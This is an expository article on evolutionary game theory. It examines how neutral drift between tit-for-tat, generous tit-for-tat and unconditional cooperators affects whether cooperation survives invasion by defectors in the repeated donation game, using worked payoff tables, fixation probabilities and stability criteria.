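# Neutral Drift between Cooperative Strategies and the Stability of Cooperation

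## Repeated games, equal payoffs and random drift

Evolutionary game theory is the study of how behaviours spread through a population when the success of each depends on what others do. A strategy is a rule for how to act. Strategies earn payoffs in encounters between members of the population, and those that earn more become more common, either because their bearers leave more offspring or because people copy whoever seems to be doing well. John Maynard Smith and George Price proposed the approach in the 1970s, and much of the work since has concerned cooperation, in which one individual gives something up so that another benefits. In a single encounter, a defector, who takes the benefit and gives up nothing, always earns more than a cooperator in the same position, so cooperation needs some mechanism to sustain it.

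Repetition is one such mechanism. When the same two individuals meet many times, each can decide whether to help based on what the other did before. Biologists call this direct reciprocity. In the 1950s, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher asked colleagues at the RAND Corporation to play several rounds of a game in which defection is the only rational choice if it is played once. The players cooperated more as the game went on. According to Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak's *Partners and rivals in direct reciprocity*, John Nash objected that Flood and Dresher had tested a repeated game, in which players can reward and punish each other, instead of the game they had in mind.

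Reciprocity has a weakness, though, because selection does not keep retaliators common when everybody cooperates. An individual who would retaliate against a defector then behaves exactly like one who never would. The two earn the same payoff, so their proportions change only by chance, a process called neutral drift. A small numerical example can illustrate the quantities that determine how much this drift matters for the survival of cooperation.

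### The donation game and its repeated form

The donation game is a simplified prisoner's dilemma. Each of two players either cooperates, which gives the partner a benefit b at a cost c to the player, or defects, which changes neither player's payoff, where b > c > 0. Two cooperators earn b − c each, and two defectors earn nothing. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator loses c and the defector gains b. All worked numbers below use b = 3 and c = 1, so two cooperators earn 2 each, while a defector facing a cooperator earns 3 and the cooperator loses 1. Whatever the partner does, a player earns 1 more by defecting than by cooperating.

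After each round of the repeated game, the two players play another with probability δ, the continuation probability. The expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ), or ten when δ = 0.9. A strategy must specify what to do after every possible history, so there are an enormous number of strategies. Most of the argument needs only a few simple ones. *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory* (Glynatsi, McAvoy and Hilbe, 2023) describes each of these by how likely it is to cooperate in three situations, written (y, p, q). The value y applies to the opening round, p to any round after the partner cooperated, and q to any round after the partner defected.

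- The unconditional cooperator, ALLC, is (1, 1, 1). It cooperates in every round whatever happens.
- The defector, ALLD, is (0, 0, 0).
- Tit-for-tat, TFT, is (1, 1, 0). It begins by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move.
- Generous tit-for-tat, GTFT, is (1, 1, q) with q above zero. It behaves like TFT but forgives a defection with probability q.

TFT and GTFT (with q below 1) are conditional cooperators. They cooperate with cooperators and, at least sometimes, defect after a defection. TFT became famous through a computer tournament of the repeated game, for which the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited experts to submit programs. It was the shortest program entered and had the highest average score, although it did not beat any opponent head to head.

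García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, compare repeated games with single rounds by multiplying the expected total payoff by 1 − δ, which gives an average per round. When ALLD plays TFT, ALLD gets 3 in the first round and nothing afterwards, because TFT answers every defection with another. With 1 − δ = 0.1, ALLD's average is 0.3. TFT loses 1 in the first round and nothing later, so its average is −0.1. In each of the other pairings, every round is like the first, so the average equals the first-round payoff.

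| Payoff per round to | against ALLC | against TFT | against ALLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| TFT | 2 | 2 | −0.1 |
| ALLD | 3 | 0.3 | 0 |

*Payoffs for b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9.*

The bottom row shows how reciprocity can stop defection from spreading. A lone defector among unconditional cooperators earns 3 while they earn 2, so defection spreads. Among TFT players, the same defector earns 0.3 while they earn 2. In general, TFT players earn more than a rare defector whenever δ > c/b, which here means a continuation probability above one third.

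GTFT lies between these extremes. A defector facing GTFT receives the benefit in the first round and with probability q in each later round, so its average payoff is (1 − δ + δq)b. With q = 0.3 this is 1.11, well below the cooperators' payoff of 2. Glynatsi and colleagues equate the defector's payoff with the cooperators' b − c to find the largest generosity at which defectors gain nothing by entering, q = 1 − c/(δb), which is about 0.63 in the example. Defectors can invade a GTFT population more generous than that, just as they can invade an ALLC population.

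### When two strategies are neutral

Take any two strategies A and B, and write u(A, B) for what A earns against B. The pairing has four payoffs:

| | against A | against B |
|---|---|---|
| A | u(A, A) | u(A, B) |
| B | u(B, A) | u(B, B) |

In a neutral game, all four payoffs are equal, so neither strategy has an advantage, whatever the mixture of the two. In an infinitely large population, it would be enough for the entries within each column to match. A finite population needs all four to match because nobody plays against themselves, so an A player meets one fewer A and one more B than a B player does. If the payoff from meeting an A differs from the payoff from meeting a B, this gives one type a small advantage, which shrinks as the population grows but is not zero.

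ALLC and TFT pass the stricter test, since the four entries in the top left of the payoff table are all 2. Many other pairs pass it too. Every strategy (1, 1, q) cooperates first and keeps cooperating with anyone who cooperates, so the value of q never affects play among such partners. Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak (2023) point out in *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* that all these strategies are neutral with respect to one another. They form a neutral set, a continuous line with TFT at one end (q = 0) and ALLC at the other (q = 1). A population can move anywhere along that line without changing what its members earn or how they visibly behave.

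Defectors break the neutrality between ALLC and TFT. Suppose a share z of the population plays ALLD and the rest play a mix of ALLC and TFT. Both cooperative strategies earn 2 against cooperators. Against defectors, ALLC loses 1 and TFT loses 0.1, so TFT's average payoff is higher by 0.9z (in general, δcz). If 1% of the population defects, TFT earns 1.979 and ALLC earns 1.97. This gap is tiny, and it is zero when there are no defectors.

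Neutrality also requires that nobody makes mistakes. After a mistake, two TFT players start retaliating against each other. Pal, Lambert and Nowak (2025) show in *Stabilizing unconditional cooperation* that in a very long game with rare errors, their average payoff drops to (b − c)/2, which here is 1 instead of the 2 they would get without errors.

### Selection in large and small populations

The standard description of selection in a very large population is the replicator equation. In words, a strategy's share grows when the strategy earns more than the population average and shrinks when it earns less, at a rate proportional to the share it already has:

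dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (πᵢ − π̄)

Here xᵢ is the share of strategy i, πᵢ is its payoff in the current population, and π̄ is the population's average payoff. In a population of only ALLC and TFT, πᵢ equals π̄ for both strategies at every mixture. The right-hand side is therefore zero, so the population keeps whatever mixture it starts with. Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, remark that this case is of limited interest in the replicator equation but becomes an important point of reference in finite populations. This is because the mixture then changes only by chance, which the equation leaves out.

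Two models of finite populations recur throughout the literature. In the Moran process, which comes from population genetics, one individual reproduces at a time. Each individual's probability of reproducing is proportional to its fitness, and a copy of the parent replaces a randomly chosen individual, so the population size N stays fixed. Fitness is an increasing function of payoff π, such as exp(βπ), where β is the strength of selection.

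Pairwise imitation is closer to social learning. A randomly chosen learner looks at a randomly chosen role model and adopts the role model's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + exp[−β(π of role model − π of learner)]).

In *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation* (2006), Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco took this formula from statistical physics, where β would be an inverse temperature. At β = 0, payoffs have no effect and the learner copies the role model with probability 1/2. As β grows, the learner becomes more likely to copy a role model with a higher payoff, and at very high β even a tiny difference in payoff determines the choice. When the role model's payoff exceeds the learner's by 1, the probability of copying is 73 per cent at β = 1 and above 99.99 per cent at β = 10.

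If the two payoffs are equal, the learner copies the role model with probability one half at every value of β. Strong selection does not stop neutral drift, because there is no payoff difference to magnify. A single defector in a hundred changes this only slightly. TFT then leads ALLC by 0.009, which raises the chance that an ALLC learner copies a TFT role model from 50 to 52.2 per cent when β = 10, and to barely more than 50 per cent when β = 1.

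Random drift changes the proportions of strategies much more slowly in large populations. In a population of 100, half ALLC and half TFT, one quarter of all pairings match a TFT learner with an ALLC role model, and half of those learners switch. At each step, the number of ALLC players therefore rises by one with probability 12.5 per cent and falls by one with the same probability. After 100 steps, an average of one revision per player, the number has typically moved by about five in either direction, or five percentage points. In a population of 10,000, an average of one revision per player typically moves it by about fifty, or half a percentage point.

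### The chance that a neutral mutant spreads

Without new mutations, a finite population of two types always ends up with only one of them. The fixation probability is the chance that a single mutant's descendants or imitators take over the population. Traulsen and Hauert derive it from a short recursion that covers both the Moran process and pairwise imitation.

Let φⱼ be the chance that strategy A eventually takes over when j individuals play it now. If nobody plays A it cannot take over, so φ₀ = 0, and if everybody does it already has, so φ at N is 1. In between, the number of A players rises by one with some probability T⁺, falls by one with some probability T⁻, and otherwise stays the same. The value φⱼ must equal the average of the values one step later, weighted by those probabilities. Rearranging gives

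φⱼ₊₁ − φⱼ = γⱼ (φⱼ − φⱼ₋₁), with γⱼ = T⁻/T⁺ at j.

Each gap between neighbouring values is thus the previous gap multiplied by γⱼ, the ratio of the chance of a loss to the chance of a gain. The lowest gap is φ₁ itself, and all N gaps together must add up to 1. Hence

φ₁ = 1 / (1 + γ₁ + γ₁γ₂ + γ₁γ₂γ₃ + …),

where the last product contains all N − 1 ratios. Under pairwise imitation γⱼ is exp[−β(π of A − π of B)], so payoffs from the table go straight into the formula.

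In a neutral game, the mutant strategy is as likely to gain a player as to lose one at every point, so every γⱼ is 1. The denominator is then a sum of N ones, and the fixation probability is 1/N. If the mutant strategy starts with i players instead of one, the same reasoning gives i/N.

*Quantitative Immunology for Physicists* (2019) also explains this without algebra, for genetic mutations. It begins with N individuals that all reproduce at the same rate. Eventually, the whole population descends from just one of them. Nothing distinguishes the N founders, so each has the same chance, 1/N, of being that ancestor.

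Selection has a much larger effect. With N = 100, β = 1 and the payoffs above, a single defector takes over a population of ALLC players with a probability of about 0.64, but a population of TFT players with a probability below 10⁻³⁴. A single ALLC mutant among TFT players, which earns the same payoff as they do, takes over with a probability of 0.01. In this example, ALLD therefore has practically no chance of replacing TFT directly. ALLC can occasionally replace TFT, however, and a defector that then appears will probably take over.

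A defector does not need ALLC to take over the whole population. A large enough minority of these easy victims may suffice, so a more useful number for judging the stability of cooperation is the chance that a neutral mutant reaches some share m of the population before it dies out. The same recursion gives this chance if the upper boundary is moved from N down to mN. The mN equal gaps now add up to 1, so the first gap, which equals this chance, is 1/(mN).

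The same result follows from the expected number of mutants, which stays at one because gains and losses are equally likely. The process ends with either mN mutants, with probability h, or none. The expected number at the end is therefore h × mN, which must equal 1, so h = 1/(mN).

In a population of 100, a single ALLC mutant among TFT players has a one in ten chance of spreading to a tenth of the population and a one in fifty chance of spreading to half. In a population of 1,000, the chance of spreading to half is one in five hundred. Most neutral mutants disappear early, but new ones keep arriving. A larger population produces more of them, which offsets each mutant's lower chance of spreading.

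Drift also takes time. By the same kind of recursion, a neutral mutant that takes over under pairwise imitation needs 2N(N − 1) steps on average. For N = 100 that is 19,800 steps, or nearly two hundred revisions per individual, a number that grows in proportion to N. The population may stay free of defectors throughout, or defectors may appear repeatedly and restore TFT's small advantage.

### Two kinds of stability

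Evolutionary game theorists defined stability well before they modelled finite populations. An evolutionarily stable strategy, once common, does strictly better than any rare mutant. Formally, if u(X, Y) is the payoff to X against Y, then for every mutant M the resident strategy S must satisfy either u(S, S) > u(M, S), or u(S, S) = u(M, S) together with u(S, M) > u(M, M). In the second case, the mutant does as well as residents against residents, but worse than residents do against mutants. A neutrally stable strategy need only do at least as well as any rare mutant, so u(S, M) may equal u(M, M) in the second case.

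ALLC is neither evolutionarily stable nor neutrally stable, because a defector earns 3 against it. Against TFT, a defector earns only 0.3, while another TFT player earns 2. But ALLC earns the same as TFT in every pairing of the two, so with these payoffs TFT is neutrally stable but not evolutionarily stable. García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, note that the repeated game without mistakes has no evolutionarily stable strategy and infinitely many neutrally stable ones.

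Drift can undo defection as well as cooperation. Hilbe and colleagues give the example of suspicious tit-for-tat, which defects in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. Among defectors, it always defects and earns the same payoff as they do, so it can become common by chance. More cooperative strategies can then take over.

Neutral stability concerns one mutant at a time, so it does not determine what happens when a second mutant arrives after a neutral one has spread. *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2015) uses the term "neutral invasion" for the rise of ALLC in a TFT population. García and van Veelen use "indirect invasion" for the whole sequence, in which the spread of a neutral mutant gives another mutant an advantage.

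Researchers disagree about whether neutral drift among cooperative strategies, on balance, protects cooperation against defectors or makes it vulnerable to them. One view, which draws on the finite-population standard of evolutionary robustness in *From extortion to generosity* (2013), is that drift protects cooperation because cooperators can replace one another at random while selection still keeps defectors out. The other is that drift eventually makes cooperators too lenient and lets defectors in. Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, still finds that cooperation typically ends this way, although mutation can slow the process in large populations.

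## How a drifting mixture of cooperators resists defectors

Both sides of this disagreement use the same model, a very large population of ALLC, TFT and ALLD players who never make mistakes. When defectors arrive, the outcome depends on how common TFT is at that point. Sigmund (2010) derives two critical shares of TFT that separate the possible outcomes in *The Calculus of Selfishness*, and Brandt and Sigmund (2005) give the same derivation in *The Good, the Bad and the Discriminator*.

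### When defectors gain and when TFT gains

Let x, y and z be the shares of ALLC, TFT and ALLD, so that x + y + z = 1. Everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. In the average payoff per round, the first round of a game has weight 1 − δ and all later rounds together have weight δ. The three strategies then earn:

- ALLC: b(1 − z) − c. It receives b from every cooperator it meets and always pays c.
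- TFT: b(1 − z) − c + cδz. It receives the same benefits, but stops paying c to a defector after the first round.
- ALLD: b(1 − z) − bδy. It pays nothing, but TFT players stop helping it after the first round.

Subtracting one payoff from another gives two simple differences:

ALLD − ALLC = c − bδy

TFT − ALLC = cδz

Defectors therefore earn more than ALLC players whenever y is below c/(bδ), which is 0.370 for b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9. The number of defectors does not affect this comparison. TFT keeps its small lead over ALLC throughout an invasion, but its share of the population can still fall, because ALLD may be displacing both.

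Under the replicator equation, TFT's share rises when TFT earns more than the population average. Its lead over the average is the sum of its leads over the other two strategies, each weighted by that strategy's share:

π of TFT − π̄ = x(cδz) + z(cδz − c + bδy) = z[δ(b − c)y − c(1 − δ)]

The last step uses x + z = 1 − y. The factor z affects only how fast TFT rises or falls. The direction depends on the expression in brackets, which is positive when

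y > c(1 − δ) / (δ(b − c)).

In the example this threshold is 0.1/1.8, or 0.056. The term δ(b − c)y is what a TFT player gains by cooperating with other TFT players after the first round. The term c(1 − δ) is the cost of helping in the first round, which a defector avoids. TFT players need to meet one another often enough for the gain to exceed this cost.

If TFT starts above the threshold, selection increases it for as long as any defectors remain, and if it starts below, selection decreases it. Only drift, mutation or some other disturbance can therefore move a population across the threshold.

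### Three invasions

Suppose that 1% of the population defects and the rest is a mixture of ALLC and TFT. The two cooperative strategies earn almost the same payoff whatever the mixture, but the defectors' payoff varies widely.

| TFT share | ALLC earns | TFT earns | ALLD earns | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.970 | 1.979 | 1.350 | Defectors decline at once |
| 20% | 1.970 | 1.979 | 2.430 | Defectors spread, then disappear |
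| 4% | 1.970 | 1.979 | 2.862 | Defectors take over |

*Payoffs per round when 1% of the population plays ALLD, for b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9.*

With TFT at 60%, defectors earn less than both kinds of cooperator, so they decline from the start. The population ends with about 61% TFT and 39% ALLC, almost the same mixture as before the invasion.

With TFT at 20%, defectors earn far more than the other strategies and spread quickly. They mostly replace ALLC, which earns less than the population average of 1.976. TFT earns slightly more than average, so it also grows. When the defectors peak at about 30%, TFT has risen to 32% and ALLC has fallen from 79% to 37%. With much of the population they exploited gone, the defectors now earn 1.22, against 1.09 for ALLC and 1.36 for TFT. TFT's growth then drives them out, and the population ends with about 69% TFT and 31% ALLC. Sigmund calls the defectors'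 temporary success a Pyrrhic victory.

With TFT at 4%, the early stages look similar, but TFT earns slightly less than the average, so its share shrinks instead of growing. When ALLC is down to 1%, TFT is still at 3.4%, but nearly everyone a TFT player meets is a defector. TFT then earns about −0.01 per round while ALLD earns 0.04, so TFT also disappears and cooperation ends.

It is possible to calculate where a failed invasion ends without following it step by step. Sigmund shows that the quantity

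V = x^((1−δ)/δ) · y^(−1/δ) · [δ(b − c)y − c(1 − δ)]

stays constant while the three shares change. A failed invasion ends with z = 0 and therefore x = 1 − y, so the starting value of V determines the final share of TFT. Setting z = 1 − x − y along the same path gives the defectors' peak. For an invasion by a very small number of defectors, the results are:

| TFT share before | Defectors' peak | TFT share afterwards |
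|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4% | 46% |
| 20% | 30% | 69% |
| 15% | 54% | 86% |
| 10% | 79% | 99% |

*Failed invasions for b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9.*

Resistance to defectors is restored most strongly where cooperation came closest to collapse. A mixture with 10% TFT loses nearly four fifths of its population to defection at the worst point, but recovers with almost no ALLC players left. A mixture with 30% TFT suffers a much milder invasion but remains more vulnerable afterwards.

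### Drift after a failed invasion

Once the defectors have gone, drift resumes from the new mixture. In the example, TFT's share is then always above 37%, because defectors can disappear only where they earn less than the cooperators. Cooperation can collapse only if drift takes TFT's share from there to below 5.6% before another group of defectors spreads and restores TFT.

The size of the last restoration affects how likely this is. While no new mutants appear, the share of TFT is equally likely to rise or fall at each step, so the chance that it drops to 5.6% before TFT takes over the population is (1 − y)/(1 − 0.056), where y is its starting share. This chance is about one in three from 69%, but only about one in a hundred from 99%. Even if TFT does take over, the protection is temporary, since a new ALLC mutant can start the drift again.

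Sigmund concludes from this, unexpectedly, that cooperators are safe only if defectors try to invade often enough. When attempts are frequent, the mixture still has enough TFT to recover from them. If attempts are rare, the population has time to drift into the zone where the next one succeeds. Brandt and Sigmund observe that defectors can therefore only hope to succeed by waiting. The required frequency of attempts depends on the mutation rate and the population size.

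The idea dates back at least to *The dynamics of indirect reciprocity* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1998). In its model, people help those who have helped others, so cooperation depends on reputation. Players who help everyone can spread by random drift among the more discriminating ones, and in some situations defectors can invade only if their attempts are rare enough.

The weakness of TFT was known earlier. Brandt and Sigmund recount that Maynard Smith had adopted the claim of Robert Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton that TFT is evolutionarily stable. Reinhard Selten and Peter Hammerstein criticised him for this in 1984, because his own definition rules it out. Maynard Smith had himself shown, in an appendix to his 1982 book, that ALLC does as well as TFT. Later analyses added that defectors that arrive in time undo the effect of drift.

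### How the benefit and the length of the game move the zones

The two thresholds depend only on the ratio b/c and the continuation probability.

| b/c | δ | Defectors fail at once if TFT is above | Cooperation collapses if TFT is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.476 | 0.214 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.370 | 0.056 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.337 | 0.005 |
| 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.741 | 0.222 |
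| 5 | 0.9 | 0.222 | 0.028 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.111 | 0.012 |

Longer games mainly shrink the zone of collapse. With b/c = 3, raising δ from 0.5 to 0.99 lowers the collapse threshold from 50% to 0.5%, because the first-round loss to a defector matters less. The threshold below which defectors can make temporary gains falls much more slowly and never goes below c/b. At this ratio, defectors can therefore make temporary gains whenever TFT has less than a third of the population, however long the game.

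Cooperation has much less room to recover in short games. As δ falls towards c/b, both thresholds approach 1 and the zone between them disappears. At δ = 0.4, for example, cooperation collapses unless TFT has at least 75% of the population, and defectors fail at once only if TFT has more than 83%. A population of pure TFT would still resist defectors, but a modest amount of drift would make it vulnerable.

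A larger benefit lowers both thresholds. At b/c = 10 and δ = 0.9, defectors cannot begin to spread until TFT has fallen to 11%, and the intermediate zone is only about ten percentage points wide, compared with 31 points at b/c = 3. TFT must therefore drift to a lower level before cooperation is in danger, but after that a smaller further decline is enough to make a collapse possible.

The lower threshold also determines how hard it is to recover from a collapse. In a population of defectors with no ALLC players, TFT spreads only if its share exceeds this threshold, c(1 − δ)/(δ(b − c)). With the standard numbers, 6 players in 100 would have to adopt TFT before it began to earn more than ALLD. Longer games lower the threshold, which makes recovery easier and collapse less likely.

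### What an infinite population leaves out

The replicator equation leaves out drift, so Sigmund has to assume small random shocks that change the mix of strategies in a population without defectors. The equation can therefore show what happens once the population reaches a given mixture, but not how often it does.

It also assumes that a few defectors will always multiply if they earn more than the average. But in a finite population, a single defector may disappear by chance before anyone copies it. With TFT at 20%, that defector earns about 0.46 more than the cooperators. Under pairwise imitation with β = 1, its imitators become numerous with a probability of only about 1 − exp(−0.46), or 37%. Otherwise the invasion dies out almost immediately and does nothing to restore TFT. Counting every appearance of a defector as a restoring invasion would therefore exaggerate the protection.

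The thresholds are sharp only when the population is very large. In smaller populations, chance can change the outcome. In the invasion that begins with 10% TFT, the calculation ends with about 1% ALLC, which is a single player in a population of 100. Chance could easily remove that player. It could also remove enough TFT players early in the invasion to turn a recovery into a collapse.

Brandt and Sigmund also assume that mutations are too rare to push the mixture steadily in any direction. They introduce defectors occasionally and let selection run to completion each time. TFT players must already be present when the defectors appear, whereas Pal and colleagues study populations that produce conditional cooperators only in response to defectors. Continuous mutation, by contrast, can change the long-run behaviour even in an infinite population.

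### Cycles driven by continuous mutation

*Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* examines such a flow among ALLC, TFT and ALLD in an infinitely repeated game. Players get 3 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. A defector who meets a cooperator gets 5, and the cooperator gets 0. A small cost k is subtracted from TFT's payoff because TFT players have to keep track of what their partners did. When defectors are absent, this cost causes selection to replace TFT with ALLC, whereas the model without the cost has only drift between them.

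Without mutation, even a very small k eventually leads to universal defection. The population may first pass through periods of cooperation, since defectors are still vulnerable to TFT when enough of it is present, but the swings between the strategies grow until ALLD takes over. Brandt and Sigmund describe the same outward spiral in the donation game with a finite number of rounds. In that game, the three strategies can in principle balance at an ALLD share of k/(cδ) and a TFT share of c/(bδ). With the standard numbers and k = 0.01, the shares are about 1% ALLD, 37% TFT and 62% ALLC, but the slightest disturbance moves the population away from them.

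Mutation can stop the swings from growing. The simplest case has a fraction μ of TFT players' offspring become ALLC players. TFT's share then changes according to

dy/dt = y(π of TFT − π̄) − μy(π of TFT),

and the share of ALLC gains the amount subtracted at the end. For some combinations of μ and k, the population settles into a limit cycle, a repeating loop that it returns to after a small disturbance. ALLD gives way to TFT, TFT to ALLC, and ALLC to ALLD again, without any strategy disappearing for good.

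Whether the three strategies cycle depends on the balance between the mutation rate from TFT to ALLC and the cost k. At a given low mutation rate, they settle into a steady mixture if k is small enough. A somewhat larger k makes that mixture unstable, and the population cycles around it. As k grows further, the cycle widens until it reaches an unstable resting point and breaks up, after which ALLD takes over. Even when a steady mixture or a cycle is possible, a population that starts close to universal defection stays there.

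Mutation in any direction can produce stable cycles. Each of the six one-way mutations among the three strategies, such as ALLD to ALLC or ALLC to TFT, does so for some values of μ and k, including pairs arbitrarily close to zero. Cycles also appear when every strategy mutates into each of the other two with probability μ. For some of the values that produce these cycles, the cycle is the only long-run outcome, so even a population of defectors eventually returns to cooperation.

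These cycles can include long periods of cooperation. In one example, 8% of ALLD players' offspring become ALLC players and k is 0.04. ALLD is almost absent for most of the cycle and becomes common only in brief spikes. This mutation keeps defection from becoming permanent even though it does not create TFT directly.

Mutation into TFT has a more obvious benefit. *Landscape and flux for quantifying global stability and dynamics of game theory* (2017), which studies the same three strategies, points out that ALLC and ALLD players who switch to TFT help ALLC succeed by increasing the number of TFT players, who hold defectors back.

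The limit-cycle study conjectures that any pattern of mutation among the three strategies can produce stable cycles when μ and k are small enough. The evidence is the cases already described and an informal check of a few others. These results make recovery from defection look less dependent on a particular kind of mutation, but they are weaker evidence about neutral drift, because in these equations a cost or a steady flow of mutants moves the population from TFT towards ALLC, whereas drift between equally successful strategies is equally likely to move it in either direction.

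## The case that neutrality protects cooperation

Researchers who see drift as protective ask whether the population keeps cooperating, whichever strategies it consists of, rather than whether TFT keeps a large enough share of the population to stop defectors. On this view, a cooperative strategy can disappear by chance without harm, as long as its replacement also cooperates and makes defection unprofitable. A set of strategies can then sustain cooperation even though drift can replace any one of them with another.

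### Weak stability

*The Evolution of Norms* (Bendor and Swistak, 2001) distinguishes two ways a common strategy can resist a small invasion. The strategy is strongly stable if the invaders' share falls, and weakly stable if its own share does not fall but the invaders may remain indefinitely. Repeated games allow only weak stability because selection cannot remove neutral mutants, an observation Bendor and Swistak credit to Reinhard Selten and Eric van Damme.

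Bendor and Swistak's definition of weak stability is more demanding than a test against one kind of mutant at a time, because it lets several kinds invade together. Whether a strategy passes can depend on how people revise their behaviour. Suppose that 90% of a population plays TFT, 5% plays suspicious TFT and 5% plays tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row. TFT and suspicious TFT take turns exploiting each other. Tit-for-two-tats does not retaliate against suspicious TFT's opening defection, so the two cooperate from the second round. With b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9, TFT earns 1.945 per round, tit-for-two-tats 1.985 and suspicious TFT 1.100, for a population average of 1.905.

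Tit-for-tat (TFT) earns more than the average, so its share rises under the replicator equation. But if everyone copied the highest earner, TFT would lose ground to tit-for-two-tats. Bendor and Swistak prove that, when the future matters enough, no strategy that depends only on a player's own dealings with each partner is weakly stable under every such process.

Under one standard process, conditional cooperators still have an advantage as a class. Bendor and Swistak (1997), in *The Evolutionary Stability of Cooperation*, compare the share of the population that different strategies need to become stable. Retaliatory conditional cooperators need the smallest share. Less efficient strategies need larger shares, and pure defection is the least robust. A cooperative equilibrium is therefore the easiest to reach and the hardest to upset, even though the mix of strategies within it can change.

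### Robustness in a finite population

Weak stability requires that a strategy's share does not fall, but in a finite population drift can always lower it. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, use the fixation probability instead. They call a resident strategy evolutionarily robust if no mutant replaces it with a probability above 1/N, where N is the population size. A mutant may still replace the residents by luck, but selection must not favor it.

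The condition for robustness depends on how strong selection is. Stewart and Plotkin (2014), in *The collapse of cooperation in evolving games*, define strong selection as a fixed selection strength β in a very large population. Under strong selection, a resident strategy S is robust if no mutant M earns more against S than S earns against itself, that is, if u(M, S) ≤ u(S, S) for every M. This is the condition for a Nash equilibrium. It also appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Stability Concepts in Evolutionary Games* as Axelrod's "collective stability".

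Under weak selection, a mutant that does badly at first may still become common by chance, so its later payoffs matter too. The 2013 paper gives the condition for robustness as

(N − 2)u(M, M) + (2N − 1)u(M, S) ≤ (N + 1)u(S, M) + 2(N − 2)u(S, S).

For a large population, this simplifies to u(M, M) + 2u(M, S) ≤ u(S, M) + 2u(S, S). Dividing both sides by three gives the average payoffs of mutants and residents when mutants make up a third of the population. A mutant therefore counts as favoured if it starts to earn more than the residents before it reaches that share.

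### Which cooperative strategies are robust

Stewart and Plotkin study memory-one strategies, in which a player chooses each move based only on the previous round. Such a strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating, p(CC), p(CD), p(DC) and p(DD), where the first letter is the player's own last move and the second is the partner's. The game goes on forever, so the first round does not affect average payoffs. A strategy with p(CC) = 1 is a self-cooperator, because two players who use it keep cooperating once both have cooperated.

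In the donation game, Stewart and Plotkin find that a self-cooperator is robust under strong selection if

p(DC) < (b/c)(1 − p(CD)) and p(DD) < (b/c − 1)(1 − p(CD)).

Under both conditions, a player loses more from retaliation than it gains by cheating. A player who defects against a cooperator gains c in that round. If the player then cooperates until forgiven, retaliation lasts (1 − p(CD))/p(DC) rounds on average, and the player loses b in each. The first condition requires this total loss to exceed c. If the player keeps defecting instead, each exploited round leads to an average of (1 − p(CD))/p(DD) rounds of mutual defection. In each of these, the player loses b − c, the payoff from mutual cooperation, and the second condition requires that total loss to exceed c as well.

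GTFT with q = 0.3 satisfies both conditions when b = 3 and c = 1. It retaliates against a defection with probability 0.7, and the retaliation lasts one round if the defector goes back to cooperating. A single defection therefore gains the defector 1 but loses it an average of 0.7 × 3 = 2.1. For every round in which a persistent defector gains 1, it has an average of 0.7/0.3 ≈ 2.33 rounds of mutual defection and loses 2 in each of them.

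With q = 0.8, GTFT fails both tests. A cheat who returns to cooperation now loses only 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 to retaliation, and a persistent defector only 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, for the same gain of 1.

| Strategy | p(CC), p(CD), p(DC), p(DD) | A defector earns | Robust under strong selection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTFT, q = 0.3 | 1, 0.3, 1, 0.3 | 0.9 | Yes |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1.5 | Yes |
| GTFT, q = 0.8 | 1, 0.8, 1, 0.8 | 2.4 | No |
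| ALLC | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 3 | No |
| TFT | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | No |

*Self-cooperators in the infinitely repeated donation game with b = 3 and c = 1. Mutual cooperation pays 2.*

TFT fails for a different reason from ALLC. It satisfies the two inequalities, but it has p(DD) = 0, so two TFT players never stop defecting once both have started. Stewart and Plotkin resolve such ambiguous cases by assuming a tiny error rate, under which TFT players earn less together than strategies that return to cooperation. Win-stay, lose-shift is one such strategy, because it repeats its last move after a good payoff and changes it after a bad one. Without errors, TFT still keeps defectors out.

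### Why cooperators can replace one another while defectors cannot

Self-cooperators are neutral towards one another, just as TFT and ALLC are. A population can therefore drift back and forth between GTFT with q = 0.3 and GTFT with q = 0.2, and defectors gain nothing from either change.

A defector among GTFT players with q = 0.3 earns 0.9, while the residents earn about 2. With N = 100 and β = 1, the fixation formula gives the defector a probability of less than 10⁻¹⁹ of taking over. Among GTFT players with q = 0.8, a defector earns 2.4 and takes over with a probability of about 0.35. Selection thus protects the strategies in the set against defectors, but it doesn't favor any of them over another.

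### How much generosity weak selection allows

The 2013 analysis begins with zero-determinant strategies, which William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012. Such a strategy forces a fixed linear relation between the two players' average payoffs, whatever the other player does. With an extortionate one, a player either earns more than the partner or leaves both with nothing. The generous ones have the opposite effect. If u is the generous player's payoff and v the partner's, then

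(b − c) − v = χ[(b − c) − u], with χ between 0 and 1.

Any departure from mutual cooperation therefore lowers the generous player's payoff more than the partner's. When χ is small, the partner loses little. Stewart and Plotkin show that, under weak selection, a cooperative zero-determinant strategy is robust if χ is below 1 but at least (N + 1)/(2N − 1). This lower limit is 0.508 for a population of N = 100 and approaches one half as N grows.

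GTFT belongs to this family, with q = (1 − χ)(b − c)/(b + χc). For b = 3, c = 1 and N = 100, GTFT is robust under weak selection only up to q = 0.28, far below the limit of 0.67 under strong selection. Win-stay, lose-shift is also no longer in the set.

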